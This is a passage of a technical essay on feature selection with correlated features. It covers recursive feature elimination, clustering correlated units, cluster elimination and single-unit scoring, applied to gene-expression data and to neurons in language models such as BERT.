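A single step can delete a whole group of correlated features only if it removes at least as many features as the group contains. A halving schedule removes the most features in its early rounds, so these carry the greatest risk, but they are also the rounds researchers most want to speed up. In Guyon and colleagues' experiments, removing features one at a time gave better results than removing them in chunks, but the difference was significant only for sets of fewer than 100 genes. They suggest removing chunks at first and switching to single features once a few hundred remain. That is reasonable for data like theirs, but an early chunk can still delete a signal that hundreds of units share.

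Yan and Zhang proposed a safeguard in 2015, in work on correlated gas-sensor data. *Feature selection with SVM-RFE*, Yan's description of the accompanying software, calls it *correlation bias reduction*. When a removal step may have eliminated a whole group of correlated features, the method puts one of them back, as *Identification of Prognostic Biomarker Candidates Associated With Melanoma Using High-Dimensional Genomic Data* explains. In the six-feature example, the method would restore one copy of A after the step that deletes all four. The remaining features would be A, B and C, which explain the full 0.5825, and the single copy of A would have the largest weight in the next round.

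Zhang, Guo and Yan (2017), in *Feature Selection and Analysis on Correlated Breath Data*, tested the combined method on one synthetic dataset and two breath-analysis datasets. They report better classification than with the original SVM-RFE and other common methods. They also studied an ensemble version to make the selection more stable. Classification should improve if the safeguard works as intended. But this improvement requires only one feature from each correlated group to survive, so it is not evidence that the method can list the group's other members.

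The safeguard also relies on pairwise correlation to identify a group, so it would miss redundancy like that of the unit that sums 100 independent units. This need not hurt prediction much, because RFE can still respond to such redundancy when it retrains, as long as no single step removes too much of it.

*Towards Data-Centric AI* (2025), a survey of methods for tabular data, describes a modified ranking criterion that uses partial least squares to capture the joint contribution of correlated features. Another modified criterion balances each feature's relevance to the target against its average correlation with other features. Penalizing redundancy helps to build a compact classifier, but it pushes duplicates even further down the list, so it doesn't suit someone who wants to find them all.

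### Choosing where to stop

RFE produces a sequence of nested feature sets but does not determine which one to use. Researchers usually choose the size that gives the best accuracy on examples outside the training data. Guyon and colleagues found that leave-one-out error, which tests the classifier on each example after training it on all the others, was of little use by itself because it was zero for many sizes. They also looked at the number of support vectors, the training examples that determine the boundary. For the colon data, this number reached its minimum of seven when seven genes remained.

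The training objective can also help show when to stop eliminating features. *Feature Elimination in Kernel Machines in moderately high dimensions* (2013) proves that, for a related method called risk-RFE, the rate at which the objective changes has a gap at the point where elimination reaches the essential features. Under the squared-weight criterion, copies make this kind of change harder to interpret. In the six-feature example, the explained variance stays flat for two rounds, falls by 0.0625 when C is removed, stays flat again when a spare copy of A is removed, and then falls by 0.16. Stopping before the first fall would keep all three signals and one unnecessary column.

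However researchers choose the size, they must keep the whole elimination inside cross-validation. In each fold, they should run every round on the training examples alone, then test the resulting sets on the held-out examples. If they first rank the features on all the data and cross-validate only the final classifier, the held-out examples have already influenced which features it uses, so the estimated error is too low. Statisticians call this *selection bias*. *Correcting for selection bias via cross-validation in the classification of microarray data* (2008) addresses it for gene data, including classifiers that use RFE.

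A failed experiment by Guyon and colleagues shows how large the error can be. Starting from genes that RFE had selected, they searched combinations for a better set. They easily found a pair with no leave-one-out errors and a wide margin between the classes, but it misclassified 13 of the 34 test patients. If researchers also use the held-out data to choose the number of features, they need another test set to measure the final accuracy.

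### What the gene experiments found

Guyon and colleagues tested SVM-RFE on leukaemia data with 7,129 genes, using 38 patients for training and 34 for testing. They compared it with scoring each gene separately, by dividing the difference between its class means by the sum of its standard deviations in the two classes. A support vector machine made no test errors with 8 or 16 of the genes that RFE selected. It made five errors with all the genes, and at best one error with genes chosen by the separate scores, when it used 64 of them.

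These figures are optimistic for both methods, because Guyon and colleagues report results for the number of genes that did best on the test set. In their significance test, the difference in errors between the two gene selections reached only 84 percent confidence. The difference in how many patients the classifier would have to leave undecided to avoid any errors reached 99 percent. The 16 genes with the best separate scores carried nearly the same information as each other, while the 16 that RFE selected were complementary. The two methods shared at most a quarter of their genes in sets of 16 genes or fewer.

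They tested whether the retraining itself helped, using 62 colon tissue samples with 2,000 genes each. Gene sets chosen by RFE consistently gave better leave-one-out accuracy than sets of the same size chosen from a single ranking by weight, particularly when the sets were small. This held for support vector machines and two other linear classifiers. However, they used all 62 samples to rank the genes, so selection bias may have inflated the accuracies.

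The colon data also contained a confounder. Normal samples tend to include more muscle than tumours do, so a gene active in muscle can separate the two even if it has nothing to do with cancer. SVM-RFE ranked the first such gene 41st, while scoring genes separately ranked one 5th. But when Guyon and colleagues ran RFE with the other two classifiers, a muscle gene ranked 4th with one and 1st with the other. SVM-RFE itself ranked a muscle gene first when it had only 31 training samples. Retraining redistributes weight among features that predict the label, whether or not they relate to the concept the researcher has in mind. Probes have the same problem when concepts tend to occur together.

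### How correlation lowers permutation importance

RFE works with any score that can be recalculated after each removal. A random forest has no weights to rank, because it averages the predictions of many decision trees, each fitted to a different random sample of the data. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre, 2013) instead studies RFE with permutation importance, the rise in prediction error after shuffling one feature's values.

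If the target is a sum of separate functions of the features, plus noise, shuffling feature j replaces its contribution, fⱼ(xⱼ), with an independent value from the same distribution. The mean squared difference between two independent values from one distribution is twice its variance, so the permutation importance is 2 · Var(fⱼ(xⱼ)). For a linear predictor with standardised features, this is 2wⱼ². Permutation importance then ranks features in the same order as the squared weight in SVM-RFE, and correlation affects both in the same way.

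Substituting the least-squares weight for a group of k features, with correlation r between them and covariance c with the target, gives each an importance of

2 · (c / (1 + (k − 1)r))².

When c = 0.7 and r = 0.5, values that Gregorutti and colleagues used in a simulation, each feature's importance falls from 0.44 with two features to about 0.001 with 62, even though the group's share of the target's variance explained rises from 65 to 96 percent. In the simulation, the average importance measured in random forests followed this decline closely.

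Correlation lowers importance only when it is positive. If two features both rise with the target but correlate negatively with each other, each one's importance increases. With c = 0.3, for example, importance is 0.18 for uncorrelated features and 0.72 when r = −0.5. A high score can therefore also result from correlation. The derivation covers regression with an additive target, and Gregorutti and colleagues could not find an equally simple formula for classification.

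Their example has two features that correlate at 0.9 and each have a covariance of 0.7 with the target, four independent features with covariances of 0.6, and some irrelevant features. By the formula, the correlated features start with importances of 0.27 each, below the 0.72 of the independent features. Once elimination removes one of them, the other's importance rises to 0.98. Recursive elimination therefore ranks the remaining feature first, while a single ranking of all the features puts it fifth.

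### Recursive and one-pass ranking compared

Gregorutti and colleagues ran five simulations, each repeated 100 times, to compare RFE with a version that ranks the features by importance once and removes them in that order. They used separate data to train the forests, choose model sizes and measure the final error. The table gives the average test error for models with five features, as the share of wrong classifications in the first four rows and as mean squared error in the last.

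| Simulation | Examples | Features | Recursive | One-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six useful features, weakly correlated | 100 | 200 | 0.028 | 0.025 |
| Three large groups: strong, weak and irrelevant | 100 | 250 | 0.115 | 0.187 |
| Four correlated groups of 15, ten weaker independent features, 430 irrelevant ones | 250 | 500 | 0.207 | 0.270 |
| Twenty groups of 40, with one feature in each affecting the class | 100 | 800 | 0.462 | 0.461 |
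| Groups of 5 and 15 with equally predictive members, 50 irrelevant features | 1,000 | 100 | 0.681 | 0.778 |

RFE was clearly better in three of the five simulations, all of which contained groups of strongly correlated features. In the second simulation, it reached its lowest error with fewer than 20 features, while the one-pass version needed about 60. With five features, however, RFE did very slightly worse in the first simulation and no better in the fourth, which contradicts Gregorutti and colleagues' conclusion that the recursive version always has a smaller error when the model is small. When each method used its best model size, the two had nearly equal errors in all five simulations. Retraining mattered much more for getting good accuracy from few features than for the best accuracy either method could reach.

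The difference between RFE and the one-pass version was largest on satellite images, where the task was to classify the ground at the centre of each 3 × 3 block of pixels. The 36 features form four groups of nine, one for each band of light, and features from the same band correlate strongly. With five features, the validation error was 0.13 for RFE and 0.48 for the one-pass version. One of the four bands was missing from the one-pass version's top ten features in all 100 runs, while RFE included that band's central pixel in its top ten 54 times.

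Some evidence counts against recursive elimination. Gregorutti and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by Svetnik and colleagues in which the one-pass version did better on a real dataset. They answer that the comparison did not examine the effect of correlation and that no simulations confirmed it. In *Using recursive feature elimination in random forest to account for correlated variables in high dimensional data*, Darst, Malecki and Engelman (2018) found that with many correlated variables, RFE lowered the importance of both the causal variables and the variables correlated with them.

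These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies do not all test RFE against the same goal. A classifier predicts almost as well with a close proxy as with the causal variable, so if RFE keeps the proxy, accuracy falls little but the cause is misidentified. In Gregorutti and colleagues' fourth simulation, which is close to this situation, only one feature in each group of 40 affected the class, and its importance was often hard to distinguish from that of its neighbours. Their successes are good evidence that RFE selects small sets of features that predict well, but they do not establish that it identifies the causal feature in a group.

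### Elimination on the units of a network

Gurnee and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, apply a form of this procedure to neurons in language models and call it *adaptive thresholding*. They train a probe, keep the neurons with the largest weights, retrain on those, and repeat with fewer neurons until a chosen number, k, remain. Probing with so few neurons, called *sparse probing*, tests how well they can predict a concept.

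RFE suits this question because if five neurons it selects predict the concept with 90 percent accuracy on new examples, then some set of five neurons can do at least that well. This is only a lower bound, because RFE may have discarded a better set along the way. Each smaller set it selects is a subset of the larger ones, but as Guyon and colleagues point out, the best pair of features need not contain the best single feature. In the six-feature example, the three columns RFE keeps explain 0.52 of the variance, while the best three explain 0.5825.

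An exact method would find the set of k neurons with the lowest training error. Checking every set is feasible only for very small k. A layer of 4,096 units has about 8.4 million pairs and 11.4 billion sets of three, so exact selection needs a way to rule out most sets without fitting them. The set with the lowest training error also may not be the most accurate on new examples. Guyon and colleagues' pair of genes with 13 test errors came from a wider search than RFE's. They suspected that RFE's restricted search protects it from fitting noise, but had no theory to explain why.

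RFE can select a small set of neurons that predicts a concept well but omits others that encode it, and readers can easily mistake that set for the complete list. For signal A, RFE keeps one column and discards three copies that encode A just as well. The selected set would be just as small if there were a hundred copies.

The amount of computation elimination requires depends mainly on how many units each round removes. The table gives the number of times a researcher must train the classifier to rank a layer of 4,096 units for one concept. The third column gives the total training time as a multiple of the time for one fit to the whole layer, assuming that training time is proportional to the number of units in the classifier. The last column covers five-fold cross-validation plus a final run on all the data.

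| Schedule | Fits in one run | Equivalent fits to the whole layer | Fits with cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit at a time | 4,096 | about 2,050 | 24,576 |
| Halve to 256, then one unit at a time | 260 | about 10 | 1,560 |
| Halve every time | 13 | about 2 | 78 |

Guyon and colleagues' complete runs took about 15 minutes on the colon data and three hours on the leukaemia data, using a Pentium processor. Computers are much faster now, but a study of a network may cover dozens of layers and many concepts, with far more examples than 72 patients. Ranking features for 50 concepts in 30 such layers would take about 37 million fits with cross-validation if features were removed one at a time, compared with 2.3 million for the mixed schedule and 117,000 for halving. Researchers therefore have the most reason to remove features in large chunks when the network is large, but a large network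 may also have enough copies of a concept for one early step to delete them all.

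## Grouping correlated units before ranking them

Recursive elimination can rank copies of the same signal far apart, and one large early step can delete them all. A researcher can avoid both problems by grouping correlated units before training the probe. Each group then enters the probe as a single column, so the probe doesn't divide weight among its members, and the researcher can list them all afterwards. This works well when the members of a group closely resemble each other, but helps much less when information is spread across many loosely related units. The groups also depend on the data and on several choices that have no standard answer.

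### The procedure

1. Run a set of inputs through the network and record every unit's activation on each one.
2. Calculate the correlation r between each pair of units, and use 1 − |r| as the distance between them.
3. Start with every unit in its own cluster. Merge the two closest clusters, and keep merging until the closest remaining pair is farther apart than a chosen cut-off.
4. Replace each cluster with one column, its representative.
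5. Train the probe on the representatives and rank them by absolute weight.
6. Give every unit the rank of its cluster.

In the six-feature example, the copies of A are at distance 0 from each other and at distance 1 from B and C, so any cut-off between 0 and 1 produces three clusters. The average of the four copies is A itself. With a ridge penalty of 0.1, the weights are 0.545 for A, 0.364 for B and 0.227 for C. Signal A now ranks first, and it would have the same weight with a hundred copies. Step 6 ranks all four copies joint first.

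Studies that look for important neurons with sparse probes often don't group correlated neurons first. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) points out that such probes should have no unique selection of neurons, because of how the lasso treats correlated features. It adds that recent work has not systematically examined what this means for interpretation.

### Choosing the data and the distance

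The correlation between two units depends on the inputs used to measure it. Suppose two units have independent noise with variance 1, and both activations rise by 3 when a concept is present. If the concept is present in half the inputs, the units have a correlation of 0.69. If it is present in 1 percent of them, the correlation is 0.08. A researcher who wants to group units that share a rare concept therefore needs a sample in which the concept is common. Ordinary text is a reasonable choice for studying the network's general redundancy.

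Small samples also produce false groups. With only 100 inputs, the correlation between two unrelated units typically differs from zero by about 0.1. A layer of 4,096 units has 8.4 million pairs, so the most extreme correlations would reach around 0.5 by chance alone. Recording more activations is easy because clustering doesn't need labels.

Taking the absolute value of r puts strongly negatively correlated units in the same cluster. This suits a linear probe, which can reverse a unit's sign by giving it a negative weight. Pearson correlation measures only linear relationships. *Review of feature selection approaches based on grouping of features* (Kuzudisli, Bakir-Gungor and colleagues, 2023) describes alternatives such as symmetrical uncertainty, a rescaled form of mutual information that can also detect nonlinear relationships. Ordinary correlation is enough to undo the division of credit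 in a linear probe, because a squared-error fit depends on the features only through their covariances.

The number of pairs limits how much of a network a researcher can cluster at once. Thirty layers of 4,096 units have about 7.5 billion pairs, and storing a four-byte correlation for each takes about 30 gigabytes. Clustering each layer separately needs far less memory, but it can't find copies of a unit in other layers.

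### Choosing the linkage and the cut-off

The *linkage* is the rule for measuring the distance between clusters. Single linkage uses the closest pair of units, complete linkage the most distant pair, and average linkage the mean over all pairs. Suppose units 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.8, as do units 2 and 3, but units 1 and 3 have a correlation of only 0.4. The distances are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. With a cut-off of 0.3, single linkage puts all three units in one cluster. Average linkage merges units 1 and 2 but excludes unit 3, because its mean distance from them is 0.4. With a cut-off of 0.5, average linkage would include unit 3, but complete linkage would still exclude it.

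Single linkage can build long chains whose ends are uncorrelated, so it is a poor choice when one column has to represent the whole cluster. Complete linkage guarantees a minimum correlation between every two members, but it may split a real group because of one weak pair. Ward linkage merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the spread within clusters. *Emergent Specialization* (2025), a study of neurons that affect rare words, applies it to the distance 1 − |r|. Ward linkage assumes Euclidean distance, which 1 − |r| is not, so its cut-off doesn't translate into a level of correlation.

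With average linkage and a distance cut-off of d, two clusters can merge only if the average absolute correlation between them is at least 1 − d. Papers use very different cut-offs. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) counts two neurons as redundant when their absolute correlation exceeds 0.8, equivalent to a cut-off of 0.2. The best-known figures for redundancy in BERT come from a cut-off of 0.7, which allows average correlations of only about 0.3. Few people would call two units with a correlation of 0.3 duplicates, since they share only 9 percent of their variance.

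Some studies use a statistical criterion to choose the grouping. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) first removes inactive and broadly responsive units, then uses the gap statistic, which compares how compact the clusters are with how compact they would be if the same method were applied to data without clusters. A compact cluster can still contain units that differ in the property the probe tests, so neither step replaces checking the clusters against the labels.

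### Choosing a representative and returning to the members

The simplest way to represent a cluster is to pick a random member. Kuzudisli and colleagues describe methods that pick the member closest to all the others, or the one that best predicts the label. Selection that uses labels needs to happen inside cross-validation, for the same reason that recursive elimination does.

An average usually holds more of the shared signal than any one member does, because it cancels some of their separate noise. For k members with correlation r between them and covariance c with the target, the average explains

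k · c² / (1 + (k − 1)r)

of the target's variance. That is as much as the best linear combination of all k members can explain. With four members, r = 0.6 and c = 0.6, the average explains 0.51 and a single member 0.36. The advantage disappears for exact copies.

Units need matching signs before they are averaged. If two of the four copies of A have the opposite sign from the other two, the average is zero on every input and the strongest signal is lost. The researcher can pick one member as a reference and flip every member that correlates negatively with it. In a loose cluster, some signs may still be inconsistent after flipping, because two units can both correlate positively with the reference but negatively with each other. The first principal component, the weighted sum that captures the most variance in the cluster, sets the signs and weights together.

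An average also varies less than its members (its standard deviation is 0.84 in the example with r = 0.6), so the researcher should standardise the representatives again before comparing their weights.

Giving each unit the rank of its cluster introduces a different error, because units that barely belong to the cluster inherit its rank too. A unit that has a correlation of 0.3 with A, and is otherwise noise, explains about 3 percent of the target's variance, half as much as C. If a loose cut-off puts it in A's cluster, it will share first place. Checking each member's own covariance with the label identifies such units and takes almost no computation.

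### Clustering in simulations and tumour data

Toloşi and Lengauer (2011), in *Classification with correlated features*, studied correlation bias and proposed clustering to correct it. They used simulated data to test lasso logistic regression, random forests and two methods designed for grouped features: the group lasso, which keeps or drops whole groups, and the fused support vector machine, which pushes the weights of related features towards each other.

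All four methods, including the two grouped ones, scored the features in a group lower as the group grew, which made their rankings misleading. Giving correlated features similar weights makes the ranking steadier, but the weight is still divided among them, as with the elastic net in the six-feature example.

Clustering the features first corrected the bias and made the models more stable and accurate. Stability should improve when the groups are distinct, because a method such as the lasso no longer has to select among nearly identical features. The gain may be smaller for a neural network, where the boundaries between groups can be unclear and the clusters may change with the sample.

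Toloşi and Lengauer also applied the methods to DNA measurements from breast and bladder tumours to look for changes that predict a tumour's characteristics. The gain in accuracy may not carry over to every classifier. A probe can predict well with its weight on any one of several copies of a feature, so correcting the ranking won't necessarily improve its predictions. Accuracy can also fall, because replacing a cluster with one column discards information that its members do not share.

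### Clustering the units of BERT and XLNet

In a 2020 study of redundancy, Dalvi and colleagues applied the procedure to two language models, BERT-base and XLNet-base. They clustered each model's 9,984 units using average linkage, with 1 − |r| as the distance, and kept one random unit per cluster. K-means and another standard clustering algorithm produced much the same clusters.

They then trained classifiers on the remaining units for eleven tasks. Four were tagging tasks, which label each word or phrase, for instance with its part of speech. The other seven involved whole sentences or pairs of sentences, such as judging whether two sentences are paraphrases. The table shows the results for BERT, with scores in percent.

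| Cut-off | Lowest average correlation for a merge | Units left, part of speech | Score | Units left, paraphrase | Score | Units left, average of 11 tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9,984 | 95.7 | 9,984 | 85.8 | 9,984 | 88.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 2,556 | 96.2 | 7,328 | 86.0 | 4,935 | 88.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1,215 | 96.4 | 4,420 | 86.3 | 2,800 | 88.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 792 | 96.2 | 2,258 | 86.3 | 1,488 | 88.2 |
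| 0.8 | 0.2 | 764 | 96.1 | 1,367 | 85.0 | 1,050 | 86.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 443 | 95.6 | 812 | 70.3 | 659 | 72.5 |

At a cut-off of 0.7, Dalvi and colleagues could remove 85 percent of BERT's units with almost no change in the average score. They report 92 percent for XLNet, but that figure averages only the four tagging tasks, for which XLNet kept about 830 units each. Over all eleven tasks, XLNet kept about 1,514 units, which is also an 85 percent reduction. The difference between the two reported figures is therefore not evidence that either model is more redundant.

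The number of clusters depended heavily on the data. With a cut-off of 0.3, clustering left 2,556 units on the part-of-speech data and 7,328 on the paraphrase data. Some of this difference comes from the set-up. For tagging, Dalvi and colleagues recorded the activations of every word in the original network, while for the sentence tasks they first trained the network further on the task and then recorded a single summary vector per input. Two units that are duplicates in one setting may not be in the other, so it is risky to use clusters made on one dataset to rank units on another.

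They also found that about 95 percent of the clusters contained only units from the same layer or from neighbouring layers. This is plausible for a transformer, where each layer adds its result to the vector it receives, so a coordinate tends to carry over from one layer to the next. But they measured this at a cut-off of 0.3, and the pattern may not hold for the much looser clusters behind the 85 percent figure. On the part-of-speech data, the number of clusters levels off at 792 and then 764, close to the 768 coordinates in a single layer. This may be because each loose cluster follows one coordinate through most of the network.

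The steady scores are weaker evidence for the clustering than they appear. Dalvi and colleagues also trained classifiers on each layer separately. BERT's final layer alone, with 768 units and no clustering, averages 87.9 percent over the same eleven tasks. This is within half a point of the score for all 9,984 units, with about half as many units as clustering with a cut-off of 0.7 uses. For part-of-speech tagging, the sixth layer alone scores 96.3. Much of the 85 percent may therefore reflect repetition between layers, and a cruder selection might have kept the scores just as steady. There is reason to expect this because, in Doimo and colleagues' image classifiers, a large enough random subset of a layer could replace the rest.

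The scores also don't show that the network can do without the units left out of the classifier. Dalvi and colleagues trained each classifier on activations from the complete network, so the omitted units still took part in computing the ones they kept. Testing whether BERT can do without a unit requires running BERT with that unit removed.

### Combining clustering with weight ranking

Dalvi and colleagues also built clustering into a three-step pipeline for choosing a small set of features:

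1. Find the lowest layer whose own classifier comes within 1 percent of one trained on all layers, and keep that layer and those below it.
2. Cluster the remaining units and keep one per cluster.
3. Rank these by probe weight with linguistic correlation analysis, and keep the smallest top-ranked set that still performs well.

For part-of-speech tagging in BERT, the first step kept 2,304 of 9,984 units, those in the input embeddings and the two layers above them. The other two steps reduced these to 300. Accuracy fell from 95.2 to 94.8 percent after the first step and to 93.9 percent after the last. Because the upper layers were dropped, only 37 million of the network's 110 million parameters are still needed.

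The sentence tasks needed far fewer units. Ten units were enough to judge whether a passage answers a question, with 89.1 percent accuracy compared with 90.2 percent for all units. For textual entailment, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, using only 30 units lowered accuracy from 69.3 to 65.7 percent, a loss of about ten of the 277 test examples. So few units were needed partly because of the extra training, which adapts the summary vector to the task and can concentrate the answer in a few coordinates.

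It is hard to tell how much the clustering step contributed. When Dalvi and colleagues ranked all 9,984 units by weight without clustering, they needed 290 units for part-of-speech tagging and reached 94.3 percent accuracy, slightly higher than with the full pipeline. For entailment, they needed 320 units instead of the full pipeline's 30, but accuracy was about three points higher. The experiments with and without clustering used different tolerances for lost accuracy, so neither comparison is exact.

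The pipeline also never adds back the other members of the clusters. This is sensible because the aim was to reduce the computation needed to run a classifier. But a researcher who wants a full list of the units that encode parts of speech would have to restore the clusters that the 300 units came from.

### Redundancy in later models

Later studies also find heavy redundancy in language models, but most don't measure clusters of correlated units. *Few Dimensions are Enough* (2025) fine-tuned BERT on individual tasks and searched for the best small sets of coordinates. Two or three coordinates nearly matched the full vector on every task except MNLI, a large entailment benchmark.

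In models that turn a text into a single vector according to an instruction, *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) found that keeping 512 coordinates, about 14 percent, lowered document retrieval scores by only about 1.5 points. Classification scores fell even less, and fell little even with just the first several coordinates. Keeping the first coordinates involves no search for duplicates, so this result again suggests that a classifier can stay accurate under almost any reasonable method of removing units.

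*Hyperdimensional Probe* (2025) reports strong correlations between neighbouring layers in Llama 3.1 and OLMo-2, two open language models. In OLMo-2, a single pattern accounted for 65 percent of the structure across 33 layers of vectors, and the next for 17 percent. This is consistent with the BERT results, but the analysis compares whole layers and doesn't identify duplicate units within them.

*Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings* (2025) studied the vectors that represent words at the input of the Pythia models, which have 14 million to 12 billion parameters. It estimated how many dimensions the vectors occupy and counted the rest as redundant. The redundant share was between 90 and 98 percent, and about 98 percent in models with 410 million parameters or more. Vectors can occupy few dimensions without any two of their coordinates being strongly correlated, so clustering could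 not necessarily remove 98 percent of the units.

### Eliminating whole clusters

Clustering and recursive elimination can also work together. Yousef, Jung and colleagues (2007), in *Recursive Cluster Elimination (RCE) for classification and feature selection from gene expression*, introduced a method called SVM-RCE that removes clusters of genes instead of single genes. They suspected that ordinary elimination discards important genes whose weights are low only because correlated genes dominate them. With their default settings, the method works as follows:

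1. Keep the 300 genes that differ most between the two classes in the training data.
2. Group them into 100 clusters with K-means, which assigns each gene to the nearest of a fixed number of cluster centres. The distance is 1 − r.
3. Train a linear support vector machine on each cluster separately, and score the cluster by its cross-validated accuracy.
4. Remove the 10 percent of clusters with the lowest scores.
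5. Pool the surviving genes, group them again into 10 percent fewer clusters, and repeat until two clusters remain.

Each cluster has its own classifier, so clusters don't share weight, and the score is in effect the marginal importance of a whole group. In the six-feature example, the cluster of four copies of A scores highest, so the method removes C, then B, and keeps every copy of A. The score is also robust to bad clustering. If K-means splits the copies into two clusters, each half scores as highly as the whole and both rank first.

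As with all marginal scores, two clusters that carry the same information both score highly, so the method can keep both and discard a lower-scoring cluster that would have added new information.

Yousef and colleagues compared SVM-RCE with SVM-RFE on six sets of tumour and other patient data. The table gives accuracy in percent for roughly equal numbers of genes.

| Dataset | About 10 genes: SVM-RCE | About 10 genes: SVM-RFE | About 100 genes: SVM-RCE | About 100 genes: SVM-RFE |
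|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia | 99 | 96 | 97 | 97 |
| Skin lymphoma, first set | 100 | 89 | 100 | 100 |
| Skin lymphoma, second set | 91 | 84 | 96 | 87 |
| Head and neck or lung tumour, first set | 100 | 92 | 100 | 90 |
| Head and neck or lung tumour, second set | 100 | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| Prostate | 87 | 93 | 93 | 94 |

SVM-RCE did better on five of the six datasets when few genes remained, and worse on prostate cancer. Several of these datasets are tiny. The first set of head and neck or lung tumours has only 28 samples, so a gap of eight percentage points is a difference of about two patients. I think the results show that scoring whole clusters can be at least as accurate as scoring single genes, but they don't reliably measure how large the advantage is.

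The method takes a lot of computation because it requires 15 fits per cluster in every round. Yousef and colleagues report about nine hours for a full evaluation on that dataset, compared with four minutes for SVM-RFE, though part of the difference came from the programming language. The fits are small and could run in parallel.

Some variants save time by changing how clusters are scored, with very different effects on correlated features. Kuzudisli et al. (2025), in *RCE-IFE*, describe one by Luo and colleagues that trains a single classifier on all the clusters together and scores each cluster by its largest absolute weight. Correlated features then divide the credit again, so in the six-feature example the cluster for A would score 0.146 and be removed first. Another variant, by Weis, Visco and Faulon, removes the cluster whose removal reduces accuracy least. This measures the conditional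 importance of whole groups and would rank A, B and C correctly.

RCE-IFE removes individual features as well as whole clusters. It scores clusters with random forests, removes the weakest, and then drops the least important 10 percent of features from each remaining cluster that has more than five features. On 20 biological datasets, it averaged 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of the classes, compared with 0.83 for SVM-RCE. It used 31 features on average, while SVM-RCE used 74.

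That gain in accuracy comes entirely from one HIV dataset, where the score rose from 0.48 to 0.80. Both methods average 0.85 on the other 19 datasets. RCE-IFE scored only 0.46 on the HIV data when it used support vector machines instead of a random forest, so the gain there came from the random forest, not the extra elimination. RCE-IFE had a larger lead over SVM-RCE on seven gut bacteria datasets, 0.79 to 0.68, but Kuzudisli et al. compared only the random-forest version with SVM-RCE, so the classifier could again be the reason. On five gene datasets, RCE-IFE scored 0.76 and plain SVM-RFE scored 0.75.

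The smaller feature sets are a clearer benefit, at least for diagnosis, where every gene in a test costs money. But RCE-IFE is worse than SVM-RCE for listing the units that encode a concept, because trimming a cluster can remove duplicates that the researcher wanted to find.

### Where grouping breaks down

Clustering by pairwise correlation can't find redundancy spread across many weakly correlated units. Suppose ten units correlate at 0.25 with each other and each has a covariance of 0.45 with the target, which makes each a better predictor than B. They lie at a distance of 0.75, so even the loose cut-off of 0.7 leaves them in ten separate clusters. With a ridge penalty of 0.1, each gets a weight of 0.134, so all ten rank below C, just as they would without clustering.

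Correlations this low occur in practice. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) examined neurons that respond to a word's role in a sentence, such as who did something or where it happened. The average correlation was about 0.24 between neurons selective for the same role and 0.10 between neurons selective for different roles. If most of these correlations are positive, neurons with the same role are about 0.76 apart on average and neurons with different roles about 0.90. A cut-off between these two distances might separate the roles, but in that range BERT's clusters had begun to lose information the classifiers needed.

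Replacing strongly correlated units with a single representative can discard useful information in the small differences between them. Any sensible cut-off would group the units N and N + 0.1Y from the earlier example. Their average is N + 0.05Y, which explains only 0.25 percent of the variance of Y, although the two units together determine Y exactly. The first principal component does no better, because it captures the noise that the units share. SVM-RCE would handle this case because it gives the classifier every member of the cluster, so the classifier can subtract one unit from the other. A researcher who has already clustered the units can check for this loss by training a small probe on all the members of each cluster and comparing it with a probe trained on the representative alone.

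Units with similar activations can also have different effects on the network's output. If the next layer uses only one of the four copies of A, clustering still groups all four and ranks them equally. The equal ranks correctly show where A is encoded, but not which copy the network uses. Even units that share a function may not be interchangeable. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) describes sets of neurons that store the same fact in a language model, where each set may also store facts that the others do not. Researchers can instead group neurons by their shared influence on the output, as *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) does, but this requires intervening on the network as well as recording activations.

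## Scoring units separately or adding them one at a time

Two approaches use neither the similarity cut-off needed to group units nor the weights of a joint probe. *Separate scoring* measures how well each unit predicts the concept by itself, so every copy of a signal gets full credit. *Greedy selection* repeatedly adds the unit that most improves prediction given the units already chosen, so it takes one copy of a signal and skips the rest. Separate scoring is better for listing all the units that encode a concept, and greedy selection is better for finding a few units that predict it well.

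### Scoring each unit by itself

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, propose a separate score called *Probeless*, because it needs no probe. For each value z of a concept, such as singular or plural, let q(z) be the average activation vector of the words with that value. The scores are

r = sum over all pairs of values z and z′ of |q(z) − q(z′)|,

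calculated for each unit separately. The unit with the largest entry in r ranks first.

For a yes/no concept, the score is the difference in mean activation between the two classes. In the six-feature example, this is twice the covariance with the label, which gives 1.2 for each copy of A, 0.8 for B and 0.5 for C. The copies of A tie for first place, however many there are. Because the difference in means is always proportional to the covariance, Probeless ranks units in the same order as Haufe and colleagues' activation pattern for an unpenalised least-squares probe.

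The score depends on the scale of a unit's activations. A copy of A with half the activation would score 0.6 and rank below B, although it carries the same information as A. Standardising the units first corrects this.

When a concept has many values, the formula also favours units that split the values into large groups over units devoted to one value. With ten values, a unit with a mean of 1 for one value and 0 for the other nine differs across 9 pairs, so it scores 9. A unit with a mean of 1 for five values and 0 for the other five scores 25. A researcher looking for noun units should therefore compare nouns with everything else instead of scoring all parts of speech together.

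Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020), in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, treat each unit as a classifier for a concept and score it by its *average precision*. They sort the inputs by the unit's activation, highest first. At each input that contains the concept, they calculate the share of inputs up to that point that contain it, then average these shares. If two of five inputs contain the concept and they rank first and third, the unit's average precision is (1 + 2/3)/2, or about 0.83. A perfect unit scores 1, and an uninformative one scores roughly the share of all inputs that contain the concept.

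Average precision depends only on how a unit's activations rank the inputs, so rescaling the activations doesn't change the score, but reversing their sign does. A mirror image of A, least active when the concept is present, gets a low score even though it carries the same information. A researcher who wants a complete list should therefore also score each unit with its sign reversed.

### Adding one unit at a time

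Greedy selection works as follows:

1. Start with an empty set.
2. For each unit outside the set, train a probe on the set plus that unit, and measure how well it predicts the label on held-out data.
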